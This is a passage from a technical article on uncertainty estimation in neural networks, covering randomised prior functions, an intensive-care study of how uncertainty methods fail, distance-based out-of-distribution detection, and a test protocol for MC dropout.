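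This can happen with the two sensors that always agreed in training. Because their inputs are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the members start with weights of standard deviation 0.1, their forecasts for the contradictory readings (2, −2) have a standard deviation of 0.28, whereas the exact value is 2.83. With weight decay, all members end at the same weights, so the spread is zero.

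Randomised prior functions, the remedy that Osband and colleagues proposed, keep the members apart deliberately. Each member is the sum of two networks:

$$f_k(x) = t_k(x) + \beta\, g_k(x)$$

The network $g_k$ has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only $t_k$. Near the training data, $t_k$ learns to cancel $g_k$'s errors. Elsewhere, nothing in training makes it do so, and the members differ. In the two-sensor example, standard normal weights in $g_k$ with $\beta = 1$ give the correct spread of 2.83, even with weight decay on $t_k$. Each member also needs its own random noise on the training targets to reproduce the small uncertainty about familiar readings. The method requires a second network for each member. In a large network, the user must choose the scale $\beta$, which affects the width of the spread much as the dropout rate does.

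### A caution from intensive care

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested most of these ideas on intensive-care records from two American databases. The networks were not recurrent and predicted death in hospital from 588 summary statistics of the first 48 hours, such as the mean and maximum heart rate.

The researchers first multiplied one randomly chosen feature by up to 10,000, which should have raised the models' uncertainty. For most methods, including MC dropout and ordinary ensembles, the AUROC for detecting the altered records instead fell well below 0.5, meaning the models assigned lower uncertainty to the altered records than to real ones. Neither temperature scaling nor training each ensemble member on a different sample of patients helped.

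Ensemble members can disagree about a feature's weight and still all be certain when the feature's value is large. Suppose ten logistic classifiers with one feature give it weights between 0.5 and 1.5. When the feature's value is 1, their probabilities range from 0.62 to 0.82. When it is 20, the probabilities all exceed 0.9999, because the weights differ in size but have the same sign. At such large values, the average would be uncertain only if the members disagreed about the sign.

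Two neural classifiers did better on the corrupted data. One was an anchored ensemble, which works like a randomised prior by pulling each member towards its own random weights. It predicted deaths slightly less well than the ordinary ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83 on the two databases against 0.85. The other was Bayes by Backprop, but it barely learned the task, with AUROCs of only 0.63 and 0.61. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that this underfitting caused its diversity.

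They then left whole groups of patients out of training. Apart from newborns, every method failed to recognise these groups as unfamiliar, including simple density models. The models barely detected emergency admissions, although their mortality predictions for this group were much worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74. An LSTM's bounded hidden state would limit the first kind of failure but not the second, since these patients had ordinary values in unusual combinations.

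### Distance from the training data

Since dropout doesn't measure distance from the training data, another option is to measure it directly. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, do this with the network's hidden states. They run the training data through the trained network, find the few directions that contain 99 percent of the variation in the hidden states, and store them as the columns of a matrix $V$. The score for a new hidden state $h$ is its distance from the plane that these directions span:

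$$d = \lVert h - VV^\top h\rVert$$

Scores on validation data set the threshold. The method needs one pass, works with any trained network and adds almost no computation.

They tested it on a bidirectional LSTM that labels parts of speech, using tweets and phrases of random words as unfamiliar text. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. For single words in tweets, the distance score was at least 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the network's ordinary confidence, and MC dropout did only fairly well. The distance score was 0.93 for whole tweets but only 0.59 for whole random phrases. The dropout network applied its masks only after the LSTM, so the comparison doesn't cover recurrent variational dropout. Across all their experiments, most of which used images, MC dropout scored only 0.002 lower on average.

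The layer determines what such a detector can find. In the two-sensor example, the training readings lie on a line, and the contradictory pair (2, −2) is 2.83 away from it, so a detector applied to the inputs would catch it easily. If the first hidden unit averages the two sensors, the pair becomes 0, the most ordinary value, and a detector applied to that unit would miss it. It therefore makes sense to monitor both the inputs and the hidden states. In the intensive-care study, density models of the inputs were best at telling apart the two databases, whose records hardly overlapped, but they too missed patient groups scattered among the others.

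### A test protocol for MC dropout

Anyone planning to deploy MC dropout can check for all these faults beforehand. The following tests require only the training records, some later data and enough computing time to retrain the network several times.

1. Split the data by time. Train on the earliest part, tune and recalibrate on the next, and measure coverage on the latest. Report it separately for each season and for the events that matter, and for whole forecast paths if decisions depend on them.

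2. Sort the forecasts into groups by predicted standard deviation and compare it with the actual error in each group. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, use this check and warn that a constant band can pass it, so report how much the predicted values vary as well.

3. Run the same network with dropout off and give it a constant conformal band. Train an ensemble of at least five networks too. Give every method the same noise output and the same recalibration, so that differences come from the spread. If the constant band does as well as the dropout band, the extra passes aren't worth their cost.

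4. Inject faults into normal records: a stuck sensor, slow drift, a dead sensor, added noise and a long gap, each at several sizes and on several sensors. Set the residual and spread alarms to the same false alarm rate, then record how many faults each catches and how long it takes.

5. Test several kinds of unfamiliar sequence. Include at least one real kind, such as another site or an operating state left out of training, as well as reversed, shuffled and smooth artificial sequences. Choose the uncertainty measure beforehand and report an AUROC for each kind, because an average can hide one that the network finds less uncertain than ordinary data.

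6. Retrain at dropout rates such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with at least three random starts each, and repeat the tests with 10, 50 and 200 passes. If the ranking of forecasts still changes between 50 and 200 passes, use more. If detection of a fault depends on the dropout rate or the random start, don't rely on the spread to catch that fault.
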